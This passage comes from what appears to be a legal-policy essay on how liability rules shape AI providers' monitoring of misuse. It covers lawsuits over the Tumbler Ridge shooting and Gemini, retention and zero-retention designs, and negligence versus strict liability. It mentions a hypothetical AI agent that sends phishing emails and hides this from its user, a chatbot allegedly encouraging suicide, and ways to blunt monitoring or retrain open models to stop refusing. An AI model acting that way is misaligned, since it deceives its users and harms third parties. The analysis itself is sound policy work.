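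A provider deciding today whether to monitor has to guess which duty, if any, courts will adopt. Suppose the invented provider with 100 harmful users sees a 40% chance of no duty, a 40% chance of a duty that covers only users its staff have judged dangerous, and a 20% chance of a duty that also covers users it should have found. Without monitoring, it pays $50 million in the last case and nothing in the others, for an expected cost of $10 million. With monitoring, it pays $5 million for the system in every case. If it deals carelessly with all ten of the users it detects but fails to stop, it also pays $10 million under either duty, for a total expected cost of $11 million.

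Not monitoring is slightly cheaper for this provider. If it deals carelessly with only four of the ten, monitoring costs $7.4 million and becomes the better choice. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that uncertainty about the law can encourage a provider to monitor if it trusts its reviewers and discourage it if it doesn't. A definite ruling that only actual knowledge counts would remove the 20% chance, and neither provider would then have a legal reason to monitor.

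OpenAI would have been in an even stronger position if it had reviewed the account and told the police. Even if the police had done nothing, the plaintiffs would have struggled to say what else OpenAI should have done. Its legal problem comes from reviewing the account without reporting it. A provider can avoid this problem by not monitoring or by reporting more, and reporting more may be easier for a company that needs monitoring for other reasons.

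The plaintiffs also have to prove that Canadian police would probably have acted on a warning in June 2025, and that their response would have prevented the shooting the following February. OpenAI could therefore lose the argument over duty and still win the case. Monitoring records do not help either side much here, since the question is mainly about what the police knew and could have done.

### Lior's narrow duty and the 38 flags

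Lior proposes a duty that would start with interactions a provider's automated systems have already flagged as potentially dangerous, so it would not cover every conversation. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because people had also reviewed the flagged content. Under this duty, a provider might have to restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities or an emergency contact. Courts would judge its response under ordinary negligence law, which would partly avoid the difficult question of whether an AI model is a defective product.

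She wants a limited duty because violence is hard to predict and false alarms would be common. Chatbot users who talk about violence also often name no victim, unlike the killer in Tarasoff, who had an identifiable target. She warns that an overbroad duty could lead companies to avoid monitoring entirely, since a company without knowledge might have no duty of care.

Lior also worries that an overly broad duty would encourage companies to surveil their users, but the same duty is unlikely to also discourage monitoring. A duty that covers many kinds of danger but begins only when the company knows of one would discourage monitoring, whereas a duty to find dangerous users would encourage surveillance. The trigger therefore matters more than how many dangers the duty covers. Lior's own version would discourage monitoring too, because a company without a classifier would have no flags to trigger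 the duty.

She replies that courts would probably reject willful blindness, given the clear evidence that serious harm is already occurring. Under the Global-Tech test, this is more convincing for a provider that tells reviewers to stop opening flags than for one that never built any monitoring. Her reply works better as a prediction about negligence, where a court could decide that a reasonable provider would have looked. But that decision would impose a broader duty than the one she proposes.

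Her second example, Gavalas v. Google, shows why the trigger is difficult to choose. Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google in March 2026 over his son's suicide. The complaint alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, carried on a romantic relationship with Jonathan and encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together. It also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but that Google never restricted it, even after he uploaded pictures of knives and a video in which he wept and said he loved Gemini.

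The Gavalas claims rest mainly on how Google designed Gemini and what it told users about the risks, unlike the claim that OpenAI failed to warn the police. They could succeed even if Google had never flagged anything. The 38 flags would matter more to a claim based on a duty to protect, but how much would depend on what happened to them. If nobody opened them, Google knew much less about Gavalas specifically than OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar, even though Google had far more flags.

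If a provider's duty begins only when a person reviews a flag, the provider can avoid the duty by leaving flags unopened. Lior seems to favor a broader duty, since she suggests that the number of flags, together with earlier cases of people harming themselves, could support a claim against Google. A broader duty would prevent that kind of avoidance, but it would also give providers a reason to raise the classifier's cutoff so that it produces fewer flags. A flag for sensitive content is also weak evidence of danger, since a grieving user could set off dozens without being at risk. A court could deal with both problems by asking whether the provider had a reasonable system for deciding which flags to open. That test would cover a company that ignored 38 serious warnings without making each flag a separate source of liability.

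OpenAI could have told the police, who protect the public, but it is unclear whom Google should have told, because Gavalas was himself the person in danger. Lior therefore suggests that even adult users may need to name an emergency contact.

### How OpenAI changed its monitoring and referrals

After the shooting, OpenAI publicly committed to expanding its monitoring, which suggests that companies don't respond to liability for knowledge only by trying to know less. In her February letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental-health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian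 police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated systems' thresholds.

O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that some of it came before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when OpenAI made the changes but had not received an answer. The date could matter in court. Federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using safety measures adopted after an injury to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from making improvements, but this protection does not cover measures adopted before the injury. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria in the autumn of 2025, the plaintiffs could ask why it did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had banned that summer.

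In March, Solomon similarly asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The review might find another user like Van Rootselaar. It would also give OpenAI specific knowledge of many users it had dismissed, whereas a provider that had deleted its old flags would have nothing to review.

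OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the resulting system. After automated flagging and human review, staff can send more serious cases for deeper investigation under structured criteria. When OpenAI bans someone, it also aims to close their other accounts. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The basic threshold is so far the same one it applied to Van Rootselaar, but OpenAI now takes a more flexible view of what can meet it.

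OpenAI has since reported at least one user who described plans to kill someone. The Korean news article *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded the places she went and planned to wait for her in a gym's parking lot. OpenAI reviewed the messages and told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought. The case shows that monitoring can lead to an arrest before anyone is hurt, but it reveals little about the new criteria, because he had named a target, a method and a deadline and would probably have met the old threshold too.

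In October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is a little over two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no earlier figure. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the number has risen since the shooting, or how many of the referrals were about people who posed no danger.

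The same announcement included changes to ChatGPT itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, and OpenAI plans to apply those stricter limits to anyone it believes is under 18. These are mostly preventive measures in Arlen and Kraakman's sense. They make ChatGPT less useful to an attacker without requiring an employee to learn who the user is, so they create less of the specific knowledge that plaintiffs want. OpenAI has not given this as a reason for the changes, which make sense for safety alone.

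All this is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a company that gets into trouble for what it knew decides to know less. But OpenAI was under political and public pressure as well as legal pressure. Canadian ministers had summoned its executives and threatened to regulate if it didn't change, and millions of people had read that it might have been able to prevent a school shooting. Monitoring less would then have been very hard to defend. Another provider that saw the lawsuits but didn't face the same publicity could more easily decide not to expand its own monitoring.

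The evidence is also stronger for reporting than for monitoring. A company can make more referrals by lowering its referral threshold while scanning the same conversations, and OpenAI promised to reassess its automated thresholds but did not promise to make them more sensitive. It may have little capacity to review more flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. A more sensitive classifier would mostly add to such a team's backlog, and a plaintiff could later point to the unreviewed flags.

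More reporting also has drawbacks for users. Geist argued for more transparency from AI companies rather than more reports to the police. OpenAI has promised some transparency in a Community Safety Report due in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If the report gives the number of accounts flagged, reviewed and referred, outsiders will be able to check whether OpenAI is looking harder for misuse or only reporting more of what it finds.

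## What AI companies monitor now, and services built so that they cannot look

OpenAI expanded its monitoring under unusual pressure after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If liability for knowledge generally discourages monitoring, other providers should be scanning less, keeping fewer records or building services whose conversations they cannot read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all kept scanning, and they publish some of what they find. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also designed business services in which the AI companies' staff do not see customers' conversations.

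### What the companies scan and how long they keep it

Anthropic runs real-time classifiers on all traffic to its most capable models, even for business customers with special privacy terms, according to its *Covered Models*. OpenAI logs the use of its API, the interface other businesses use to build its models into their products. It tells developers that these logs can contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs, and that it normally keeps them for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. In 2025, Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models let it keep such logs for 55 days.

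Some records last much longer. In 2025, Anthropic's rules for its consumer chatbot let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A company that mainly feared what plaintiffs might find would probably delete the scores first, since users don't need them.

Some of Anthropic's business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and replies once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its new Mythos-class models, its most capable, and began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through.

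Only a small group of approved reviewers can open these conversations, for example after a flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The log protects customers from snooping, but a plaintiff who has to prove actual knowledge could also use it to show exactly when an Anthropic employee opened a particular conversation. Anthropic chose to know more when the legal risk was easy to see. It made this change two months after the first Tumbler Ridge families sued OpenAI, and eight months after a judge had accepted stored prompts as evidence of Anthropic's own knowledge in the lyrics case.

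### Bans and threat reports

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the six months before.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
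| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These counts are at best a rough guide to monitoring. Anthropic banned more accounts in late 2024 than in the following six months, but this does not show that it had stopped monitoring. In early 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcing its usage policy, but by the end of that year it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules about which countries can use Claude. Growth in the number of users must also explain some of the increase.

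The latest figure works out at about 63,000 bans a day, which suggests that people read few of these accounts before the ban. At five minutes per account, reviewing them all would take more than 650 Anthropic reviewers eight hours every day. Automated systems almost certainly make most of the decisions, and no employee learns from an automated ban what the user was doing. Quicker and less careful bans could explain the rise in successful appeals, although mistakes about a user's country may just be easier to correct.

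Under a knowledge-based liability rule, the safest response for a provider is to ban accounts without reading their conversations, because it stops helping the user and never learns what he planned. A provider that feared liability could therefore ban more accounts every year while learning less about each one. There is no sign that Anthropic automates bans for this reason, and automation is much cheaper than human review anyway.

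Few cases reach the authorities. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other records and 28 in emergencies. It made about 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter, more than the number of content requests it received in those six months, though one request can cover several accounts. The police depend heavily on the provider's choices about what to monitor for what they learn about dangerous users.

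All three companies also publish accounts of serious misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) runs to more than 140 pages and covers cases including suspected state-sponsored hackers, spyware vendors and a network of fake dating apps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scams and covert influence operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Gemini and on investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that responds to computer break-ins. Alongside that report, Google announced that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to attack a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that was probably developed with the help of AI.

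These reports give plaintiffs evidence of specific knowledge. Someone defrauded through the dating apps could use Anthropic's report to show that the company had found the operation. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic had disrupted the activity in every case it described. In the invented example of the provider with 100 harmful users, a threat report would describe some of the 50 users the provider stopped and none of the ten it detected but failed to stop, so publishing it would add little liability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) disclosed a little more, since it included an influence operation, probably Russian, that had come back.

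### Why they monitor anyway

Monitoring protects the provider's own business. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models, a form of corporate espionage in which someone questions a model at length to copy it. The records used to detect such copying can also reveal fraud and hacking. A provider that stopped keeping these records to avoid learning about its users' crimes would make its models, its most valuable asset, easier to copy.

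Reputation can also encourage monitoring. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but competition for scarce staff is a plausible reason to monitor, and liability law does little to weaken it.

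Anthropic has accepted a larger cost to improve its misuse filters. In November 2026 it disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Holding back a finished product loses sales, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news.

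The pause is better evidence that Anthropic cares about preventing misuse than that it wants to know what its users are doing, because it could build excellent filters and still review very few flags.

Public promises and regulators also put pressure on AI companies to monitor misuse. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its own models, in September 2023. A company that breaks such a promise risks legal action under consumer-protection laws like the one Florida is using against OpenAI. Some other laws require monitoring.

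In the invented example, a provider monitors despite an actual-knowledge rule if the commercial benefit of monitoring exceeds $15 million. For the largest companies, the benefit is probably above the real-world equivalent of that threshold. For a small provider with no public profile and no valuable model to protect, it could easily be below, and such a provider is also less likely to publish anything about its monitoring.

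### Zero data retention for business customers

Business customers have pushed providers toward knowing less about how their services are used. Anthropic correctly predicted in a risk report that its 30-day data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*). Amazon Web Services made some models unavailable to customers who would not let it share their data with the models' developer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the retention policy a "big unforced error".

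In August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models, while Anthropic required data logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic dropped its retention requirement soon afterward, less than three months after it took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

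OpenAI's system, called Private Safety Processing, leaves prompts and replies on the customer's infrastructure or stores them under encryption keys the customer controls. Software searches for patterns across related conversations. When it finds one, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert but nothing the user wrote, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use that alert to decide whether to act against the customer.

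Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company designed with more than 100 businesses. Anthropic's software flags possible misuse directly to the customer's own reviewers. Nobody at Anthropic reads the flags, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This should work well when a hacker has stolen a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to know, but it would work badly if the customer's own managers were running a fraud, since the warning would go to them.

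Both designs leave the provider with little specific knowledge. If an employee of an OpenAI customer planned an attack with the model, OpenAI might learn that the account had set off a severe alert, but not what the employee intended or whom he meant to hurt. But OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate a severe risk, and its staff may then read flagged content. It must notify the customer in writing before doing so, which would also warn a dishonest customer. A provider that received repeated severe alerts and never used this power would be easier to call willfully blind than one without it.

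Both companies say they built these systems because of their customers' privacy and regulatory obligations, such as rules about who may see privileged legal documents. Neither announcement mentions the provider's own liability. The order of events supports their explanation, because Anthropic introduced retention on its own initiative and gave it up after customers objected. But the explanation would be just as true if a company also liked the legal protection, and the company would have no reason to admit that.

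OpenAI's developer documentation comes closest to showing a concern with liability. It says that customers who choose zero retention are responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for "any moderation and reporting requirements under applicable law". This would make sense even if OpenAI were not concerned about liability, because the customer holds the data. The clause binds only the customer, so a victim could still sue OpenAI.

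OpenAI keeps child sexual abuse images for staff to review even under zero data retention. It attributes this to the federal duty to report them, a duty it could have avoided by not scanning the images. In this case, a duty triggered by knowledge seems to have led a provider to keep more data.

### Encrypted chat and models on the user's device

Confidential computing could bring similar privacy to ordinary chatbot users. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor that even the computer's operator cannot read, and the user's device checks which software is running there before it sends anything. Since 2024, Apple has used a system built on this principle for requests too demanding for its phones. Depending on the design, a provider may still see who has an account and how heavily they use it. A classifier can run inside the sealed area and block a reply, but the designers must decide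 in advance whether any alert can leave that area.

Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access to conversations, but lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. If nobody at the company can read a banned user's messages, it is hard to tell whether the ban was a mistake.

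Some services that advertise encryption offer less than this. Proton, a Swiss company, encrypts the stored chats of its Lumo assistant so that only the user can open them. But its servers still have to process each prompt in readable form to answer it, so Proton could scan prompts at that point.

One public statement does connect encryption with a lawsuit. In November 2025, while news publishers were demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company was speeding up its privacy plans, including encryption that would make messages unreadable even to OpenAI. Stuckey presented the plan as protecting users, and promised that automated systems would still pass threats to life to a small team of reviewers. The lawsuit was about copyright, not dangerous users. Even so, the statement suggests that plaintiffs' demands for records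 can encourage a provider to make them unreadable, much as Arlen's analysis would predict.

When a model runs on the user's own phone or laptop, its developer normally sees no prompts. Apple and Google both put small models on phones, citing privacy, speed and the ability to work offline, and they also save the cost of servers. They can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests and build a filter into the software, which prevents some misuse without revealing who attempted it. Models small enough for a phone are much less capable than the largest ones, so the loss of monitoring matters less for now.

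### Open weights

A developer gives up the most control by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers. The developer may see how many people download the model but cannot read their prompts, ban them or stop them from retraining it to no longer refuse requests. If a hosting company runs the model for other people, it becomes the provider and has to decide whether to monitor.

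Developers usually give commercial reasons for publishing weights. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed system, and that customers could run them cheaply without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Developers seem unlikely to publish weights to avoid knowing about misuse, because they have tended to see liability as a threat to open release. Meta opposed a California safety bill that year partly because it would create liability for open models.

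Open weights also limit what other providers can learn from monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that people who misuse AI may switch between models at different stages of an operation. The influence operation that came back in 2025 had used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. If the second model runs on the operation's own computers, no provider can monitor that stage.

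### What would reveal an effect of the law

The large providers still monitor for misuse, but liability could affect how they do it. A provider can scan every conversation and still have its staff review fewer of the flagged ones, review them later, delete reviewers' notes sooner or stop writing down opinions.

Suppose a provider flags 10,000 conversations about violence every month. One year, its reviewers open 5,000 of them within a day and write a short assessment of each. The next year, they open 1,000, two weeks late, and only tick a box for each. The provider now knows far less, but its published count of banned accounts could still rise if software makes most of the bans.

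Outsiders could detect such a change if providers published, for each kind of misuse, how many flags their systems produced, how many a person opened and how long that took. Outsiders would also need to know when the provider changed its classifiers' cutoffs and how long it kept flags and reviewers' notes. The European Union already makes companies publish some moderation data in a standard form. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* uses templates designed to make providers comparable, but it covers only ChatGPT's search feature. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also covers only the services that fall under the law.

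Even detailed figures would not separate the effect of the law from that of cost. The best test would be a legal change that affected only one kind of misuse. Suppose the California court held that OpenAI had a duty to warn, but only because its staff had reviewed the shooter's account. Providers that feared such a duty would probably then review fewer flags about violence but just as many about fraud. Publicity about shootings would encourage them to review more flags about violence, which could hide the effect.

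Internal documents would be more direct evidence. YouTube's co-founder explained in an email why he was removing a flagging link, and breach lawyers described their motives to interviewers. A similar message at an AI company might well be privileged, though the ruling against Meta in the District of Columbia shows that privilege has limits. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are a likely place for one to emerge, because they depend partly on who at OpenAI decided not to report the account, and why.

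## Negligence and strict liability as alternatives

If providers review fewer flags because they fear what they will learn, courts and legislatures can choose a rule under which ignorance is no defense. Under negligence, a victim can argue that reasonable monitoring would have found the user who attacked her. Under product liability, she argues that the model's design was unsafe, whatever the company knew about that user. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the model caused the harm, although some proposals exclude harm that the user intended.

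The table assumes that courts apply each rule to AI providers, which is still uncertain.

| Rule | Does looking add to the provider's liability? | Does not looking add to it? | Does the provider pay for a user's deliberate crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if records show carelessness | Yes, if reasonable care includes monitoring | Only if it was careless |
| Product liability | Yes, if records help prove a defect | Only if the lack of monitoring is a defect | Only if a defect contributed |
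| Strict liability for all harm | Yes, if records help victims trace the harm | Yes, because more harm occurs | Yes |
| Strict liability for unintended harm only | Sometimes, but records can also clear the provider | Not for misuse | No |

### Whether a provider owes a duty of care

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI developers. Negligence is already the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm.

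Misuse is a harder case because someone else commits the crime, and courts usually impose no duty to stop other people's crimes. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives two exceptions. A defendant may have a duty if it has custody of the wrongdoer or a similar relationship with him, or if it actively made the danger worse. The therapists in *Tarasoff* had a duty because of their relationship with the patient. An AI provider fits the second exception better, since its model may have given the user help he could not easily have found elsewhere.

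Courts also consider how dangerous a product or material is. Car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold a driver's license. But in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that an organization that possessed anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. AI models are hard for courts to place on this scale because the same model may draft emails, which makes it more like the car, and be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, which makes it more like the anthrax.

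In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company that releases a model without checking how people might misuse it or adding effective safeguards. A criminal uses the model to write a computer worm he could not have written alone, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law, but they expect courts in different states to disagree, as courts have about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. They also point out that many developers publicly acknowledge the risk of serious misuse, which makes it harder for those developers to call such misuse unforeseeable.

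A court could accept a duty in the worm case and still reject the Tumbler Ridge families' claim that OpenAI should have called the police. The worm's victims complain about what the model did, and a filter that blocked the reply would have been enough. The families' failure-to-warn claim is about what employees should have done with information about a user. A duty limited to the model's replies would encourage automated scanning but give the provider little reason to have anyone review what the scans flag.

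Ramakrishnan gives one example in which the duty does extend to monitoring. A user kills himself with information from a chatbot, and the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of his distress. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might set a high bar for such claims but should not rule them out. The developer would then be at fault for missing what it should have found, which is the constructive-knowledge rule. Because the user harmed himself, a court would not have to decide whether the developer was responsible for someone else's crime.

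Congress could settle by statute whether AI developers owe a duty of care. According to Stone, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg, a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

### What reasonable monitoring would mean

If a duty exists, a jury normally decides what reasonable care required. Choi explains that following industry practice is not a complete defense, because the whole industry may be too careless. A developer's ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse either, but it does not have to adopt research that few others have put into practice. A provider with no classifier for violent threats would therefore have trouble defending itself today, since its largest competitors all have one.

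It is harder to decide where to set the cutoff, how many flags people should read and how quickly. Choi doubts that the field has settled standards for such decisions. The federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment" and says that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks.

He suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. A doctor who follows a school of thought held by a respectable minority of the profession has taken enough care. Under this standard, a provider could probably defend a system like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in which staff see alerts but not conversations, but would have more trouble defending a decision to do nothing.

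A standard based on custom is risky because it depends on what providers choose to do. If most of them stopped reading flags, the custom would disappear, and a victim could not fault her attacker's provider for stopping too. Ordinary reasonable care is better in this respect because a jury can find the whole industry at fault. But it is less predictable, which was also Arlen and Kraakman's worry about a duty to monitor.

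### When a missing safeguard is the defect

In American product liability law, a victim of a defective design does not have to prove what the manufacturer knew about the person who misused the product. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost, so a missing safeguard can be the defect. If a chatbot keeps suggesting targets after a user describes a planned attack, and other chatbots end such conversations, a plaintiff can point to the others as the alternative design.

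This works only if the model is a product, and courts disagree on whether software is one. In 2025 the trial court in the Character.AI suicide case held that a chatbot is a product. The companies agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. In 2023 a California court had decided that social media platforms are not products, although it let negligence claims against them continue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a template state law that would classify the most advanced AI models as products.

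Product liability would probably encourage providers to block dangerous replies more than to review flagged conversations, because a classifier is part of the product and a review team is part of the company's operations. Ramakrishnan criticizes product liability for its focus on finished products rather than procedures. A provider could satisfy it with a filter that refuses dangerous requests and keeps no record of who made them. That would prevent some harm, but nobody would learn that a user had made the same request 50 times in different words.

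### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, so older models stay under the old rules. Member states must write it into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

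A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". A provider would argue that planning a murder is not such a use. That argument will be harder to make for companies that publish regular reports on how criminals use their models.

If the product was defective, the user's crime does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. For example, a woman injured by a stalker who used a defective chatbot to find her can recover her full loss from the provider, which may then try to get some of it back from him. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people do not use for work. A fraud victim who has lost only money cannot claim under it, though fraud is a common misuse of AI.

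The rules on evidence matter more for monitoring. Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within limits that protect confidential information. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. This discourages a company from hiding its records, but a provider that never scanned conversations has no flags to disclose, so the presumption probably would not apply to it.

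Another presumption partly closes that gap. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect. The company can rebut the presumption only with evidence. A provider with good logs might show that its filter refused the stalker's requests and that he found the address elsewhere, whereas one without logs could only say so. Records therefore give a careful provider some protection, and a provider without them takes a risk.

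The directive also deals well with companies that avoid studying their own products. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time. Because this test is objective, a company's own lack of research does not help it meet the test. In the United States, Meta's research on teenagers became evidence against it, and a competitor that had commissioned no such research faced less risk. Under the European test, Meta's documents would still help a claimant, but the competitor could not use its ignorance as a defense.

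The directive does not cover claims that a company was careless in ways unrelated to a defect, such as failing to call the police. Each country's own law still governs those claims. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules to fill the gap. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split on this in October.

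### Weil's case for strict liability

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that the negligence inquiry is too narrow. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been adequate. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether AI companies used established safety practices, but not whether they should have built such a system at all. Strict liability would make a company consider every way of reducing harm, because the company would pay for whatever harm remained. Weil thinks this is particularly important for people who never chose to use the system and so cannot punish its maker by taking their business elsewhere.

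Ramakrishnan replies that courts can and do find it negligent to sell a product that is too dangerous to be sold at all. Pennsylvania's highest court said this in 2014 about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He also seems right that a jury would have little patience with a developer who said its model's behavior was impossible to predict. But this disagreement is mostly about whether to release a model. Monitoring is an ordinary precaution, like a driver watching the road, and a court can judge whether a provider did enough of it. Strict liability therefore has less of an advantage over negligence for misuse than for the dangers Weil is mainly concerned with.

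His own legislative proposal, a Rhode Island bill (SB 358) that he helped design, does not cover deliberate misuse. It addresses cases where, for example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to send phishing emails and steal people's identities and hides this from the user. The developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the user had asked for phishing emails, the victims could not use the bill against the developer.

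The bill would have a fairly welcome effect on monitoring by giving developers a reason to keep conversation logs. A developer can defeat a claim by showing that the user wanted the emails sent, and the conversation is the best evidence of that, although some logs would instead show that the user was innocent. The bill would not, however, give developers a reason to act on what they learn about criminals from the logs.

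In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It appears to be the bill described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its effect on misuse would depend on whether "unintended" refers to the user's intention or the developer's. If it refers to the user's, the clause works much like the Rhode Island bill and does not cover the man who plans a shooting. If it refers to the developer's, the clause could cover nearly all misuse, since no developer intends its model to help a murderer. Representative Lori Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which is meant to help third parties sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

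### Making developers pay for all misuse

A legislature could make developers strictly liable for deliberate misuse too. Ramakrishnan objects that this would make them withhold useful things. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft merely because its model taught the thief to program.

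Under strict liability, a provider would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask for a certain piece of security code will use it to do $1 million of damage. Each answer carries an expected liability of $100. If the code is worth $200 on average to the people who ask, society is better off when the model answers, but a provider that earns a few cents per answer would refuse.

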